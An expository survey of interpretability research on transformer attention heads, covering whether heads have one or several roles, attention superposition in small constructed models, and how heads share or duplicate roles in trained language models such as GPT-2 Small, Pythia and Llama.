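The question of what counts as one role also came up in an online discussion of induction heads, where a researcher argued that these heads do an unspecified amount of work besides induction. Christopher Olah, a co-author of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, replied that a component can be described inaccurately without having several roles. He imagined a neuron in an image model that researchers call a golden retriever detector, until they discover that it detects floppy ears and responds to several breeds of dog. The neuron still has only one role, which the researchers had described incorrectly.

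Much of the research on induction heads fits this account. Saanum (2025) found that some induction heads prefer the token after the most recent match, while others prefer the token after the earliest one. Some also use the tokens before the match to choose a continuation that is more likely to be right. Such a head still continues repeated patterns, but it follows a more exact rule than the usual description suggests. According to *Some common confusion about induction heads*, the term "induction head" can refer either to a behaviour or to the simple mechanism in which one previous-token head feeds one induction head. More complicated combinations of heads can produce the same behaviour, so a head that doesn't fit the simple mechanism may still have only one role.

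Olah thinks that most induction heads are at least mainly induction heads, and that previous-token heads are even clearer examples of heads with a single role. He bases this on an informal look at many random examples, and accepts that induction heads may have weaker secondary roles. The survey of GPT-2 Small offers some support, since all ten leading features of head 6.9 were induction features. Generalising is risky, however, because a head's behaviour can differ between test prompts and training data. Head 1.4's induction behaviour mattered in the test prompts, but across the training data the head more often attended to the tokens just before the current one.

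Olah was defending a view of certain types of head, and didn't claim that components usually have one role. In the same discussion he described an early, casual study of how language models do arithmetic. He first looked only at arithmetic expressions and found what seemed to be partial explanations. When he returned to the full range of training text, every component he thought he had understood turned out to do other things, which were often its main role. Similarly, in the survey of GPT-2 Small, some of the heads that help with the name-completion task had no features related to it among their top ten, perhaps because the task isn't their main role.

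He argues that if a head is mostly monosemantic, other computations will interfere only slightly with its main one. The head would then write only weak outputs in its secondary roles, and a misfire in one of them might do little harm even if no other head compensated. Harmful misfires are therefore a greater worry in head 1.4, where the model depended heavily on at least two roles in the test prompts, than in an induction head that occasionally does something else.

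### The answer-selection head

The head in Haiku that copies content marked as relevant is a real example of Olah's distinction. Researchers first identified it on multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues also saw it operate in a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers, so the head might seem at first to have several roles.

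PCA had shown clusters for the line-width head, but this head's queries, keys and outputs each formed a continuous cloud. The head copied in every case, so only its attention rule seemed to vary. For instance, the query feature for multiple-choice questions never occurred with the key feature for sentiment.

The case for a single rule is that the key matrix brings together features that are almost perpendicular to one another in the residual stream. The features it places closest to the "correct answer" feature also mark content as relevant, but in other settings. The query side showed the same pattern. But for the years role of the line-width head, the closest features were all about years.

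Luger and colleagues therefore favour a single general role, but they aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a few examples and can't describe the role precisely enough to test it. A phrase like "relevant content" can fit almost any example after the fact. The head could instead have several closely related roles with no clear boundary between them.

Another Haiku head, the one that linked Ivory Coast to Zambia, falls between these two cases. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities is foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. This is because its weights reverse a similarity in the residual stream. After removing the average vector, Luger and colleagues found that a country and its own cities point in somewhat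 similar directions there, with a mean cosine of 0.17. But the mean cosine between the head's query for the country and its keys for those cities is −0.47, so the head tends not to attend to them. For cities in other countries, the mean cosine between query and key is about zero.

In ordinary text, however, this explanation covers only part of what the head does. Some of its strongest examples don't involve places, and others link places in the same region without any odd one out. These examples could reflect a second role or a broader rule that nobody has identified. A high success rate on sentences written for one behaviour shows that the behaviour is real, but not how much of the head's activity it explains. The same caution applies to the prompts for heads 1.4 and 10.2.

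### How to settle the question

Luger and colleagues propose a direct test for a head like the line-width head. Researchers would find weights for three new heads, each performing only one of the behaviours, and check whether their outputs add up to the original head's output. If they did, this would be strong evidence that the original head combined three separate roles. Luger and colleagues present this test as a goal for future research and don't report having run it.

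The new heads would need to be meaningful as well as accurate. A head's OV matrix is already a sum of many simple terms, so dividing it does not by itself show that the head has several roles. Each new head should respond in its own set of contexts and stay close to its resting state elsewhere. Splitting the answer-selection head into a multiple-choice head and a sentiment head would be unconvincing if both needed nearly the same weights.

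Softmax creates a further difficulty, because roles moved to separate heads would no longer compete for attention. In the earlier example with a pronoun inside brackets, giving each role its own head would raise the weight on "Mary" from 0.25 to 0.75. A successful split should therefore match the original closely when only one role is active, but could differ when several are. Those differences would measure how much the roles interfere with each other.

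To show that a head has only one role, researchers would need a written description that predicts where it attends across ordinary text. Luger and colleagues suggest that a person or another model could then compare the description with every example in a dataset and flag those that don't fit. The description would still hold if the exceptions were few and unimportant, but if they formed a pattern, the head would probably have another role. Researchers have come closer to this standard for the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small, which appears to have a single role.

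### Heads that several tasks use

Another way to look for heads with several roles is to compare the heads that a model needs for different tasks. In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) did this with Gemma-9B, one of Google's openly available models. The tasks were spotting grammatical errors such as "that actresses", checking sums, and checking answers to short word problems. For each task, they trained a simple classifier to tell correct examples from incorrect ones using the vector in the model's final layer. If removing some heads made the classifier less accurate, those heads had contributed to the distinction.

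They then searched for a small set of important heads for each task. Restoring any ten heads from the set had to recover at least a quarter of the accuracy lost by removing the whole set. Checking every possible set would take too long, so they first identified the most important layers and then repeatedly tested random groups of heads from those layers. They ran the search 20 times per task.

The sets overlapped unevenly. Grammar and arithmetic shared many heads that appeared to be only weakly important. Arithmetic and word problems shared more of their consistently important heads. Each task also had a few especially important heads that the other tasks used little, which Chowdhary and colleagues call "super-heads".

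These results show that tasks reuse heads, but not that the reused heads are polysemantic. A head might do the same thing in two tasks, as the answer-selection head seems to do in multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification. The three tasks in this experiment all used a yes-or-no format, and the grammar task depended on whether a noun was singular or plural, which is related to number. A head that helps with all three might respond to quantities or prepare the yes-or-no answer. A super-head for grammar could also have unrelated roles that none of the three tasks uses.

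### Whether larger models have more polysemantic heads

No one seems to have directly measured how polysemanticity changes with model size. Gould and colleagues found successor heads in models of a wide range of sizes, but looked for other roles in detail in only one of those models. Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on models with up to 2 billion parameters, but inspected every head only in GPT-2 Small. Comparing head 1.4 with the line-width head can't show the effect of size either, because researchers selected both heads for their unusual behaviour and studied them with different methods.

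There are reasons to expect either result. Larger models have more heads, which should make it easier for important roles to have their own heads. Olah expects this when a model has enough capacity. But he also expects larger models to learn more specific attention rules, and if the number of rules grows faster than the number of heads, each head might have to implement more of them. Settling this would require running the same survey, with the same standard for related features, on models that differ mainly in size. The Pythia models would be suitable because they cover a wide range of sizes and share the same training text.

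## How heads share a role in small constructed models

Nobody knows in advance which computations the heads in a trained language model have to perform, so it is hard to tell why several of them contribute to one task. Researchers therefore also study small models with artificial tasks, where they can work out what the heads must produce together and compare it with what each head does.

### A role that appears only in the sum

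*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which two heads perform three roles. The model should predict token A in context A, token B in context B and token C in context C. Head X is active in contexts A and B. In both, it adds 1 to the logit of token A, adds 2 to the logit of B and subtracts 2 from the logit of C. Head Y is active in contexts A and C. In both, it adds 1 to the logit of A, subtracts 2 from the logit of B and adds 2 to the logit of C.

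| Context | Active heads | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X and Y | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | X | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| C | Y | 1 | −2 | 2 |

The model always predicts the right token, but neither head performs role A. In context A, head X alone would predict B and head Y alone would predict C. The model is right because the heads' contributions to B and C cancel. Someone who checked which token each head promotes most would find roles B and C and miss role A.

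In attention superposition, a network stores roles across combinations of heads. If each head can be active or inactive, two heads have three combinations with at least one active head, and ten heads have 1,023. The network can't use all of these freely, because each combination's output is the sum of its heads' outputs.

Sharing gives no protection in this example, because whenever a single head is active or inactive at the wrong time, the correct token no longer scores higher than all the others. If X fails to activate in context A, the model predicts C. If X activates in context C by mistake, it cancels most of what Y wrote, and the model predicts A.

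A role can also consist of several simple tests. Chughtai and colleagues illustrate this with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One component adds 1 to "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant adds 1.5 to "false". The number 12 passes both tests, so "true" scores 2 and the model accepts it. The number 8 passes only one, so "true" scores 1 and the model rejects it. They suspect that models tend to use such sums because combining several shallow computations is easier than carrying out one long chain of steps. But neither test can replace the other, so losing either one would make the model reject 12.

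### The skip-trigram model and its correction

The idea of attention superposition dates from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a collection of preliminary research notes. The researchers used skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "if A occurred earlier and the current token is B, predict C", as in "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay".

Both phrases seem to require attention to "keep", but they need different outputs, so a single head that handles both makes the "keep … in bay" error. Anthropic calls such rules OV-incoherent.

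The researchers trained one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain OV-incoherent skip-trigrams were unusually common. When there were more of these skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads. The researchers took this as evidence that heads can store "attentional features" in superposition. An attentional feature is a relationship between two tokens that may correspond to a combination of heads instead of a single one.

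They did not yet understand the algorithm behind this result. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), they reported that two heads are enough to implement a large number of OV-incoherent skip-trigrams without error. For the "keep" phrases, the solution would work like this:

1. Head 0 always attends to the current token and promotes the word that would complete the phrase. At "in", it adds 5 points, say, to "mind". At "at", it adds 5 to "bay".
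2. Head 1 attends to "keep" if the text contains it, and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of head 0's output.

"Mind" therefore gets its 5 points after "in" if "keep" is present, and the two outputs cancel if it is absent. Head 0 can treat "in" and "at" differently because it reads the current token instead of "keep". The model can handle another phrase, such as "keep … under wraps", without an extra head.

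The heads share every rule, but they aren't backups for each other. Without head 1, the model would promote "mind" after every "in". Without head 0, nothing would promote "mind", and head 1 would suppress it whenever "keep" was absent.

Trained models divide the skip-trigrams between the heads rather than separating the two jobs this cleanly. But Anthropic's researchers were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description, at least in the strict sense that treats features as directions in activation space.

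A critic in an online discussion went further and argued that the model had found a natural division of the task that the researchers hadn't thought of. The rules outnumber the heads when counted as skip-trigrams, but they can also be described as two computations, "predict" and "cancel unless the first word is present", with one for each head. On this view, a researcher's failure to recognise an algorithm isn't evidence that the network performs more computations than it has heads. Other claims of shared roles need the same caution, since a role that seems to be spread over several heads may turn out to be several smaller roles with one head each.

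### Heads that read different tokens

In a follow-up, other researchers designed a task in which the last token is 0 and the right prediction depends on which two of the numbers 1 to 4 came before it, in either order. The same number can occur twice. Because the answer depends on both numbers, a head that attends to a 3 can't determine it from that token alone.

A one-layer model with two heads learned to solve the task perfectly by ranking the numbers in opposite orders. In one example, head 0 attended to 2 if it was present, and otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. Head 1 used the order 1, 4, 3, 2. Whenever the text contained two different numbers, each head attended to a different one.

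The rankings also convey which numbers are absent. Suppose the text contains 3 and 4:

- Head 0 attends to 3, so the text can't contain a 2. The head promotes the answers for 3 with 1, 3 with 3, and 3 with 4.
- Head 1 attends to 4, so the text can't contain a 1. The head promotes the answers for 4 with 2, 4 with 3, and 4 with 4.

Only the answer for 3 and 4 appears in both lists. If each head adds 2 points to every answer in its list, the right answer gets 4 points and every other answer gets at most 2. Removing either head would leave three answers tied, so this role has no redundancy either.

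The researchers regarded this as another form of attention superposition. The critic pointed out that one head could solve the task if its value vectors had at least four entries, enough to give each number its own direction. One of the researchers agreed, and later accepted that overlapping contributions from several heads don't prove superposition. But two-head models with value vectors that large still shared the task by learning the opposite rankings, so a shortage of capacity can't fully explain the sharing.

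### Gated attention blocks

Another group tried to undo attention superposition by training a replacement for the attention layer. They started with a four-head model that had learned five OV-incoherent skip-trigrams. They counted a head as encoding a rule if the model still ranked the right token first after they removed any combination of the other heads. Four of the rules passed this test with a single head. The fifth, which predicts 9 when a 0 occurred earlier and the current token is 4, depended on all four heads.

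The replacement, called a gated attention block, had eight heads, each with a gate that computed a number between 0 and 1 for every pair of positions and multiplied the attention weight by it. A closed gate lets a head write nothing, which softmax alone doesn't allow. Training pushed the new block to reproduce the old layer's output and penalised it when several heads had open gates for the same pair of positions. After training, each of the five rules had its own head.

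This resembles the test that Luger and colleagues proposed for the line-width head. But the experiments covered only toy models. The penalty also doesn't separate heads that share a role by reading different tokens, as in the task with opposite rankings, and it doesn't compare heads in different layers.

The method also can't show whether a shared role had any redundancy. The penalty discourages two heads from doing the same thing for the same pair of tokens, so as well as separating overlapping rules, it would probably merge two heads that back each other up into one.

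### Five features in two heads

A later toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) fits the idea of superposition more closely. The researchers generated five "true" heads, each with its own attention patterns and OV matrix, and trained a smaller model to reproduce their combined output with two heads. The smaller model learned weights for mixing the five true heads into each of its two heads, and the same weights applied to both the attention patterns and the OV matrices.

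Let $m_f$ be the two mixing weights of true head $f$, written as a vector in the plane. If $h(f,g)$ is what a head would write with the attention pattern of $f$ and the OV matrix of $g$, the two new heads together write

$$\sum_{f}\sum_{g} (m_f \cdot m_g)\, h(f,g)$$

The terms with $f = g$ are the outputs of the true heads, which the model needs. The other terms are interference, in which one head's attention pattern triggers another head's output. Interference between two true heads disappears if their vectors are perpendicular, but five vectors in a plane can't all be perpendicular to each other. If they have length 1 and point to the corners of a regular pentagon, for example, neighbours interfere with strength 0.31 and the other pairs with strength −0.81.

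The vectors in the trained model formed a geometric arrangement much like those that earlier toy models learned when they stored more features than they had dimensions. The OV matrices had to be sparse, with mostly zero entries. With dense matrices, the researchers mostly saw no signs of superposition. One likely reason is that sparse heads read and write only a few entries of the residual stream, so an unwanted output is often zero or affects unused entries. The model also replaced negative outputs with zero, which removes some of the interference.

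In this experiment, however, the model was given the attention patterns and did not have to compute them. The mixed patterns also did not have to be positive or sum to one, as they would under softmax. The result therefore shows that such mixing can be useful, but not that query and key matrices can produce it. It also does not show whether real language models use attention superposition. According to Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues in *Progress on Attention*, this toy model was part of the reason Anthropic's interpretability team made attention superposition a priority.

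### Regression heads with opposite signs

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, studied a task in which the model predicts a number instead of a token. The model receives 40 examples, each with a list of numbers $x_\ell$ and a target $y_\ell$. The target is a weighted sum of the list's entries plus noise, and the weights change from one sequence to the next. The model must then predict the target for a new list $x_q$.

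Each head in the trained one-layer model compares $x_q$ with the examples and computes a weighted average of their targets:

$$\mu \sum_{\ell} \text{softmax}_\ell(\omega\, x_\ell \cdot x_q)\; y_\ell$$

A positive head has positive $\omega$ and $\mu$, so it gives more weight to examples similar to the new list and adds their targets. A negative head has negative values, so it gives more weight to dissimilar examples and subtracts their targets. When $\omega$ is small, each head's average is close to the plain average of all the targets, plus a small correction. If the two heads have values of equal size and opposite sign, the plain averages cancel and the corrections add:

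$$\hat{y} \approx \frac{2\mu\omega}{L} \sum_{\ell} y_\ell\, (x_\ell - \bar{x}) \cdot x_q$$

Here $L$ is the number of examples and $\bar{x}$ is the average of their lists. This is close to one step of gradient descent, a standard method that fits a model by repeatedly correcting its errors. One head can't do this alone, because nothing would cancel the plain average.

He and colleagues then trained models with two, three and four heads on this single task. All of them learned the same predictor. The active heads had an $\omega$ with a magnitude of about 0.13. The $\mu$ values of the positive heads added up to about 3.5, and those of the negative heads to about −3.5. In models with more than two heads, the extra heads either joined the positive or negative group or became "dummy heads", whose weights fell to zero. The outcome seemed to depend on the random starting weights and the training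 algorithm.

The result shows why identical heads don't necessarily back each other up. Suppose two identical positive heads supply 1.75 each. If one fails, the other still supplies only 1.75, while the negative group still subtracts 3.5. The plain averages no longer cancel, and the useful correction shrinks by a quarter. A dummy head can't compensate for the loss because it writes nothing.

Roles begin to overlap when the model has more than one task. In He and colleagues' two-task experiment, each list had six entries and two targets. The first target depended on entries 1 to 4 and the second on entries 3 to 6. With four heads, the model used a separate pair of heads for each target, and each pair ignored the two entries irrelevant to its target. With only two heads, the same pair served both targets and weighted all six entries nearly equally.

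With three heads, every head contributed to both targets. One was positive for both, one was negative for both, and the third was negative for the first target and positive for the second. The following numbers are simplified, but they closely follow the learned pattern and meet the conditions that He and colleagues identified, up to an overall scale:

| Head | $\omega$ for entries 1–2 | $\omega$ for entries 3–4 | $\omega$ for entries 5–6 | $\mu$ for target 1 | $\mu$ for target 2 |
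|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

A group of entries' influence on a target is the sum, over all heads, of each head's $\omega$ times its $\mu$. For target 1, entries 1–2 get 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 and entries 3–4 get 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. Entries 5–6 get 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, which is correct because they are unrelated to target 1. The same calculation for target 2 gives 0, 3 and 3. Three heads therefore approximate what four heads do with separate pairs.

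The drawback of sharing heads is that both tasks depend on every head. Without head 3, the influences on target 1 become 2, 3 and 1, so irrelevant entries affect the prediction. The same happens to target 2. In the four-head model, removing a head damages only one task.

He and colleagues expect superposition whenever a model has $N$ tasks and more than 2 but fewer than $2N$ heads. But they tested only two tasks with three heads, and the learned pattern varied between training runs.

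### Independent computations in shared heads

The two regression tasks overlap because both use entries 3 and 4. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* examines whether fully independent computations get separate heads. It trains transformers on sequences generated by several independent hidden factors. To predict the next token, the model must update a separate estimate for each factor, and it stores these estimates in perpendicular parts of the residual stream.

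The heads need not take one factor each, because the task determines only what all the heads together must add to each estimate. One head can handle one factor, several heads can share a factor, or one head can contribute to several factors. The arrangement depends on the number of heads, the course of training, and the spectrum of the process that generates the data, which affects how quickly older tokens lose their relevance.

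Attention patterns can therefore be hard to interpret even when the combined computation is exact. The study deals with this by introducing effective subspace attention, a measure that combines how much each head attends to a token with what its OV circuit then sends to one part of the residual stream. In a simple version of the idea, each head only rescales what it copies. If head $h$ multiplies its output to factor $f$ by $c_{h,f}$, the factor's effective attention from position $i$ to position $j$ is

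$$E^{(f)}_{ij} = \sum_h c_{h,f}\, A^{(h)}_{ij}$$

Imagine two heads that read two earlier tokens and serve two factors, P and Q:

| Head | Attention to token 1 | Attention to token 2 | Scale for P | Scale for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The effective attention for P is 0.6 on token 1 and 0.4 on token 2. For Q it is 1 on token 1 and 0 on token 2, although neither head attends only to token 1. A different model could have one head for each factor, with these weights as the heads' attention patterns. The two models' heads would look quite different, but later layers would receive the same information.

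### Scarcity and freedom

A shortage of heads explains some of the sharing in these models. The regression heads handled both tasks when there were three of them but handled separate tasks when there were four, and the model with five features had only two heads for them. How many heads a model needs also depends on the rest of the network. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) notes that a single head can approximate almost any function if a neural network processes its output and the head has enough dimensions or numerical precision.

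Two heads shared the task with opposite rankings even though one had enough room for it, and extra regression heads sometimes joined a group that already worked. Scarcity doesn't explain either case. Training rewarded only the heads' total output, so the work could be divided among them in many ways.

Neither reason for sharing a role requires the heads to back each other up. A network that is short of heads has few to spare as backups. The freedom to divide a sum among heads in different ways makes backups possible, but a division with no surplus can fit the training data equally well. The regression and skip-trigram models also learned their tasks with all their heads working, so training did not directly reward backups.

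Regression is an especially unfavourable setting for redundancy, because the output must match a particular number and any surplus is an error. A language model, by contrast, can raise the right token's logit higher than that token needs to win, and Chughtai and colleagues point out that small contributions to wrong tokens do little harm if the right one ends up far ahead. Several heads could then together contribute more than the minimum, and the right token might still win if one head were removed.

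## How heads share roles in trained language models

In a small constructed model, researchers can calculate what the heads must produce together. In a trained language model, they usually start from an observation, such as several heads attending to the same token, and then have to find out what kind of sharing lies behind it. Three arrangements are easy to confuse:

- **Duplication:** several heads attend to the same token and write the same information in the same direction.
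- **Divided content:** several heads attend to the same token for the same reason, but each copies different information from it.
- **A joint role:** the role appears only in the sum of several heads' outputs, and no head shows it alone.

Suppose three heads attend from "sat" to "cat" in "the cat sat". If all three record that the previous word was "cat", they are duplicates, and later layers may still get enough of this information when one head fails. If one head records the word itself, another that it is a noun and another that it is singular, losing any one head removes information that the others don't provide. When heads perform a role jointly, as in the toy task where two heads rank numbers in opposite orders, losing one head usually makes the result wrong.

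Heads that share a role are clearly redundant only when they duplicate each other's work, and even then, if one is removed, the others must write strongly enough to preserve the role. Attention patterns show where heads attend but not what they write, so they can't distinguish heads that write the same content from heads that each write a different part of it.

### Splitting weights without regard to heads

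The most detailed evidence comes from Bushnaq and colleagues, a team led from Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. Their small language model has four layers with six heads each. Its residual stream has 768 entries, and each head's query, key and value vectors have 128 entries each.

Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces called subcomponents:

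$$W \approx \sum_c w_c\, r_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent reads its input along one direction, $r_c$, and writes along one direction, $w_c$. Unlike SVD, the method doesn't require perpendicular directions, and it allows more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. It chooses the subcomponents by their effect on the model's predictions.

A separate network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each position in a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training pushes these values toward zero while requiring the model's output to stay nearly the same when unimportant subcomponents are weakened or removed in any combination. Some combinations are random, and an optimiser chooses others to disrupt the output as much as possible. Varying the combinations matters because two subcomponents can cancel each other, so that removing one changes the output but removing both does not. A test that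 removed every unimportant subcomponent at once would wrongly treat both as unimportant.

However, importance values don't directly reveal backups. If either of two subcomponents could do a job alone, the method would have to mark at least one as important, but it could mark the other, a working backup, as unimportant.

A subcomponent can cross heads because the model stores the query matrices of a layer's six heads as one large matrix, and the method splits the large matrix. Each $w_c$ therefore has 768 entries, 128 for each head, and one subcomponent can affect the queries of all six. The same is true of keys. If $c$ is a query subcomponent and $k$ is a key subcomponent, the pair adds this amount to the attention score in head $h$, up to a constant:

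$$(r_c \cdot x_i)\; m^{h}_{ck}(i-j)\; (r_k \cdot x_j)$$

The outer factors depend on the two tokens and are the same in every head. The middle factor depends on the head. It also depends on the distance between the tokens, because this model encodes position by rotating its queries and keys. One pair can therefore implement the same attention rule in several heads, with a different strength in each.

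The method split the model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were ever important, and an average of 205 were important at each position. The decomposition only approximates the model. With just the important subcomponents active, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The decomposition held up reasonably well under about 20 steps of adversarial optimisation but broke down completely after 160.

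### One attention rule in most of a layer

Head 1 in layer 1 (counting from zero) is an ordinary previous-token head. On average, it places about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Other heads in the layer also attend to that token, but less strongly.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that one query-key pair drives this behaviour across the layer. It consists of the largest query and key subcomponents, which are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. The pair adds most to the attention score when the two tokens are close, and has a weak or negative effect at longer distances. This holds in head 1 and several others, and only head 4 seems not to be involved.

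They tested this by ablating query subcomponents one at a time. Removing the one in this pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect. Subtracting only the pair's contribution from the attention scores also eliminated attention to recent tokens in the heads where it had been moderate or strong.

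This is good evidence that the heads share one attention rule, but because the ablation removes the rule from all of them at once, it doesn't show whether the remaining heads would be enough if one failed. It also points to a weakness in this kind of sharing, since heads that depend on the same query direction can fail together, for instance if an earlier layer writes something misleading along that direction.

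### Whether the heads carry the same information

Bushnaq and colleagues ask whether these heads carry distinct information or duplicate it, perhaps to make the model robust to noise. To find out, they compared the heads' OV circuits. For each head, they computed a matrix that describes which directions the head reads and how strongly:

$$R_h = (W_{OV}^{h})^\top W_{OV}^{h}, \qquad S(R_a, R_b) = \frac{\langle R_a, R_b\rangle}{\lVert R_a\rVert\,\lVert R_b\rVert}$$

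The product $\langle R_a, R_b\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The overlap $S$ is 1 if two heads read the same directions in the same proportions, and 0 if they read no directions in common. Reversing the order of multiplication in $R_h$ compares the directions the heads write in the same way. The researchers also weighted each direction by how much the model's activations vary along it, so that unused directions would count for little.

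Two unrelated heads will still overlap somewhat, because each reads 128 dimensions out of 768. Without the weighting, the expected overlap between random heads of this size is

$$\frac{128}{768 + 128 + 1} \approx 0.14$$

With the weighting there is no simple formula, so they estimated the random baseline by simulation.

The overlaps in what the heads read were close to this baseline or slightly below it, and the overlaps in what they write were close to it or slightly above. One pair, heads 1 and 2, had OV matrices more alike than chance would predict, but even they seem to write to quite different directions. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that there is "very limited, but nonzero, redundancy". They suggest that the heads divide the content so that together they can read more from a token than one head alone. Elhage and colleagues had described the same use of extra heads with matching attention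 patterns.

The heads that share the previous-token rule therefore mainly carry different content. But the overlap measure averages over everything a head reads or writes, so it can miss duplication in a narrow role. For example, if two heads each read 128 directions with equal strength, and ten of those directions are the same while the rest are perpendicular, the overlap is only 10/128, or about 0.08. Those ten directions might still be all that a particular role needs. The low scores show that the heads aren't copies of one another, but more than one head may carry some of the same information.

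The measurement also couldn't isolate previous-token behaviour. The researchers restricted the data to tokens where the pair's key subcomponent is important, but it is important on nearly every token. The OV circuits they compared also serve all the heads' other roles.

### Punctuation and linking verbs

The same query subcomponent takes part in a second, more selective rule. It pairs with a key subcomponent that is important on 16% of tokens and is active on punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the" and "and". The pair directs attention to an earlier boundary in the text, which could help the model close a bracket or continue a list.

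Almost every head in layer 1 follows this rule, but at different ranges. Head 4 attends to boundaries many tokens back, heads 0 and 5 attend to ones a few tokens back, and head 2 attends weakly to very recent ones. If head 4 failed, the others probably couldn't replace it for brackets opened many tokens earlier.

Overall, the heads overlap little in what they read from boundary tokens, while their write directions are somewhat more alike than chance would predict. However, for each of the six heads, the five value subcomponents that align best with its reading directions on these tokens include the same two. One is active on punctuation and symbols, and the other separates words like "the" from words with more content. At least some information about boundaries may therefore pass through several heads, and an average overlap can hide this kind of partial duplication.

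A third rule handles phrases such as "it is" and "there is". Its query subcomponent is active on forms of "to be" and similar linking verbs, and it pairs with two key subcomponents, one active on "it" and the other mainly on "there", but also on "here" and "it". Both pairs therefore detect "it is", though not equally well. In a sentence containing "make it probable", only the "it" pair directs attention to "it". The information passed on is also similar, since the same four value subcomponents are the most likely to be important when either key subcomponent is.

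These overlapping detectors provide limited backup for each other because they rely on the same parts. Both are strongest in head 3, with a smaller effect in head 5, and they share a query subcomponent. A failure of that subcomponent would disable both detectors, and a failure of head 3 would remove most of their effect. The "it" detector also produces false triggers. A linking verb late in a text often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues did not trace how the detectors affect later layers, so it is unclear whether these false triggers do any harm.

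### Replacing a few heads with thousands

Another approach is to train a new attention layer made of simpler units and then match those units to the original heads. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for every layer of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. Their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), replaces the 12 heads in each Pythia layer with about 6,000 units and the 32 heads in each Llama layer with about 32,000.

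Each unit works like an attention head with a one-dimensional OV circuit, so it reads the attended token along one direction and writes along one direction. Only the 64 most active units contribute at each position in Pythia, and the 128 most active in Llama. Training adjusts the units until their combined output matches the original layer's.

The QK circuits are less simple. The researchers kept them at full size and let groups of units share them, because the replacement worked noticeably worse with smaller circuits. A Pythia layer's 6,000 units share 96 QK circuits. He and colleagues acknowledge that this sharing makes it doubtful whether the units can be understood independently.

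They report that about 25% of the units are each spread over several original heads. One of them is an induction unit that promotes "you", for example when "thank" occurs again after an earlier "thank you". Heads 0 and 7 in layer 5 of Pythia-160M, both induction heads, contribute almost equally to it.

This pair is a better candidate for duplication than the previous-token heads, because both heads write the same output under the same rule. But equal contributions overall don't show that the two heads are active on the same texts. If one specialises in long repeats and the other in short ones, like some induction heads in GPT-2 Small, one might be inactive when the other fails. Even if both are active, the model might need both contributions to predict "you".

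The 25% figure also doesn't measure how many roles are shared between heads. It depends on how evenly heads must divide a unit before it counts as spread out, and it counts units, which can be much narrower than roles. Luger and colleagues point out that methods with one-dimensional outputs split a broad role, such as copying repeated text, into many parts. Lorsa has separate induction units for "ve", last names and abbreviations, among others, and three units in one layer have the same description, "abbreviations in parentheses". Two induction heads that share one role could therefore account for many of the units that are spread over several heads. The figure also misses any role shared by heads in different layers, because Lorsa decomposes each layer separately.

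Some Lorsa units also perform a role jointly. When Llama-3.1-8B processes "36 + 62 =", three units carry information about the first number to the last position. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, a second for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. None of the units is redundant for this prompt. Without the first, any number ending in 6 would fit. Without the second, five numbers would fit, and without the third, three would. But these units belong to the replacement layer, so the example doesn't show how many of Llama's own heads take part.

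### A feature for questions that begin with "Which"

Sparse autoencoders can also find outputs that heads share when they are trained on all the heads in a layer together, as Kissane and colleagues did. One feature they present is active inside questions, as in "Which pass option", and promotes a question mark.

In addition to the slice lengths that they used to survey GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues can measure how much each head contributes to a feature on a particular text. Before the SAE sets negative values to zero, a feature's activation is, apart from a constant, a sum over heads:

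$$f = \sum_h e_h \cdot z_h$$

Here $z_h$ is the head's output before its output matrix, and $e_h$ is the part of the SAE's weights that reads that head.

The per-text measure helps show whether heads are redundant. Suppose three heads attend to "Which" and each contributes 2 to the feature. If one fails, the activation falls from 6 to 4, which may still be enough to predict a question mark. Suppose instead that each head contributes 6, but only on its own kind of question. The slices could look the same in both cases, but in the second, one head's failure would remove the feature completely on that head's kind of question.

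He and colleagues report that Kissane and colleagues used SAEs to find features to which several heads contribute, and they regard this as evidence of attention superposition. But simple duplication would also produce such features. He and colleagues also cite the 90% estimate for GPT-2 Small, which concerns how many roles a head has and doesn't show that other heads share those roles.

### The dispute over confirmed cases

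Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they suspect some roles are spread over several heads, but have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They would count a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. They exclude a group of heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 that jointly determine where to break a line, because each of those heads is interpretable alone.

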